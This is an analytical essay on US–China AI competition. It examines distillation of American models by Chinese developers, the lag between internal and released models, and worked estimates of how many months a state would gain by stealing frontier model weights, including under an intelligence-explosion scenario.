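Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when a reporter asked about this, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it attributed the improvement to more reinforcement learning on the same base model, with more varied tasks and more compute. Z.ai has an interest in giving that explanation, which doesn't rule out distillation.

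Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that distillation is not the major factor, because a company can copy a model's answers but not the practice tasks, the systems for running them or the methods for combining them. He gives more weight to skilled staff and fast releases. He has also heard that American data companies sell practice tasks to Chinese developers, who can therefore buy some of what a spy would otherwise have to steal.

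*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the strongest case for the agencies' view. It points out that an American model can also clean a rival's training data and grade the attempts of a model that is learning by trial and error, so distillation can support reinforcement learning, though the rival still has to do the training. CNAS also argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to go to such trouble if it didn't help. But it acknowledges that nobody can measure the benefit properly without training the same Chinese model twice, once with the American outputs and once without.

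The companies also seem to differ widely in how much they distill. By SCSP's tally, Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert estimates that the last three companies' exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. If all exchanges were equally long, MiniMax's share would be well over 100 billion tokens and DeepSeek's about 1.4 to 3.6 billion, which is less than the 6.4 billion Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's worked examples. Anthropic counts only the campaigns it catches on its own service, so the true figures could be much higher. Distillation probably helped several of these companies a good deal, but the published evidence doesn't establish that it is the core of what all six do.

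Some developers use American models directly. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and improve its own software. MiniMax also claims that one of its models helped train itself.

### When borrowing closes a gap

Epoch AI argues that borrowing from the leader closes a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute. A new method that makes both of them three times as efficient leaves the ratio unchanged:

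(10 × 3) / (1 × 3) = 10.

If distillation makes only the follower more efficient, say fivefold, the ratio falls to

10 / (1 × 5) = 2.

Copying methods often does little to help a follower catch up. Leading companies can also read what Chinese developers publish and hire researchers from competitors, and some methods save more compute in larger training runs, which favours the leader. Distillation helps a follower catch up more because the leader already has the model being distilled. Epoch AI guesses that distillation helps the follower as much as having several times more compute, though probably not ten times more.

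The evidence for this guess is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of how it was made. Smaller models also benefit less from distillation. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, while a model with 32 billion parameters distilled from it scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

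Theft is the most effective kind of borrowing by Epoch AI's test, because the follower gets the whole model at its original size while the leader gains nothing. But the theft happens only once, and the leader still has more chips.

Epoch AI also notes that leaders can keep their most powerful models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. A rival without access can't distill or rent those models, so theft may be its only way to get one early.

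### How far internal models run ahead of released ones

The few dated examples suggest that the best internal models are between six weeks and four months ahead of what the public can use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, as scaling01 notes, and the company announced its limited release on 7 April. The February version may have been less finished than the one announced. Anthropic released Fable 5, its first comparable model for general use, in June, three and a half months after staff got Mythos Preview. OpenAI released o3 almost four months after announcing it in December 2024, by Epoch AI's dates. The curve that Anthropic published in December 2026 included three unreleased models, one of which dated from August.

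Chinese developers hold finished models back for less time than American ones do. Lambert estimates in Interconnects that Z.ai probably takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better internal models than Z.ai or Moonshot, so comparing release dates understates their lead.

Withholding a model from release doesn't keep its abilities out of rivals' reach for long. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's report from September 2026, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Anthropic's model. In July, scaling01 had projected that Chinese models would need about 9 to 11 months to match Mythos Preview in general ability. Both could be right, because the report covers a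 single skill and the projection covers an average of many. A state that wanted Mythos Preview only for building hacking tools would have gained about half a year by stealing it.

Developers also replace their models quickly. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI released a new version every eight weeks on average. Anthropic released a new Opus model about every ten or eleven weeks from August 2025 to May 2026. But each new version is a fairly small improvement. OpenAI's models gained about eight points on Epoch AI's index over the five versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or less than two points per version. A stolen model one version out of date would still be well ahead of Kimi K3, which trailed Fable 5 by about five points.

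### How many months a theft gains

Suppose that the internal model is three months ahead of the developer's best released one, that the rival is six months behind the released one, and that adapting the stolen model takes one month. On the day of the theft, the stolen model is 3 + 6 = 9 months ahead of the rival's own. During the month of adaptation, the rival's own models would have improved by a month, so on the day the thief can use the stolen model, it is

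3 + 6 − 1 = 8

months better than what the thief would have had. Other inputs give quite different answers. All the figures in the table are in months.

| Case | Internal model ahead of release | Rival behind release | Adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Rival as close as Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Rival as far behind as Ahmed reports it could fall | 3 | 9 | 1 | 11 |
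| Developer releases its models after six weeks | 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Thief struggles with unfamiliar chips | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Thief steals a model already on sale | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The rival's distance from the frontier affects the result most, because it is the least certain input. If the lead were the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, the gain would be 14 to 26 months. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain's internal models and needs a month to adapt Agent-2, so the same calculation gives a gain of five months. If copying the weights takes several months, the gain shrinks by that amount too.

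So do any models the rival itself is holding back. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thinks it quite possible that Chinese developers have very good private models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. If Lambert is right about how soon Z.ai releases its models, there is little to subtract for Z.ai.

The first example also assumes that the thief would otherwise rely on its own models. A thief that can rent the best released American model through a transfer station gains only 3 − 1 = 2 months on the day the stolen model works, and two months later it could rent one just as good. But a rented model is a poor substitute for a stolen one in secret research, because the thief has to send its code and plans to American computers, can't train the model further, and loses access if the developer closes its accounts.

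Without further training, the stolen model's lead over the thief's own models shrinks by a month every month. It would reach zero after eight months, so the average lead over that time is four months. To stay ahead, the thief has to use those eight months to build something better.

A lead measured in months also doesn't show what the models can do. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, argues that governments should judge Chinese models by their abilities as well as by how far they trail American ones. The same applies to a stolen research model. A gain of eight months could take the thief from models that need constant direction to one that can run a research programme, or only from one fairly good programming assistant to a better one.

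### What an intelligence explosion would change

In an intelligence explosion, the developer makes more progress in each month of its head start. Suppose it has kept its research model in-house for three months and now has a progress multiplier of 10. By *AI 2027*'s accounting, its overall progress is 5.5 times as fast as normal. If it ran at that speed for all three months, its internal model is 3 × 5.5 = 16.5 ordinary months ahead of its released one. The rival is still six months behind the released model, and its own multiplier of 1.5 makes its overall progress 1.25 times as fast as normal.

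| | Ordinary pace | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen model's lead over the rival's own on the day of the theft | 9 months of progress | 22.5 months of progress |
| Developer's progress while the thief spends a month on adaptation | 1 month | 5.5 months |
| Time until the rival's own models would have caught up, once the stolen one works | 8 months | 17 months |

The theft now saves the thief more than twice as much time, since its own models would need 22.5 / 1.25 = 18 months from the day of the theft to reach the same level. But by the time the stolen model works, the developer's newest model is 5.5 ordinary months ahead of it instead of one. If adaptation took three months, the developer would be 16.5 ordinary months ahead.

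These figures assume that the rival can't get more help from the developer's models as the explosion proceeds. If the developer kept releasing its newest models, the rival could distill or rent them, and the theft would be worth less. If the developer released nothing, each month the thief waited would add 5.5 − 1.25 = 4.25 ordinary months to the stolen model's lead over the thief's own model, so the thief would have a strong reason to wait, as China does in *AI 2027*.
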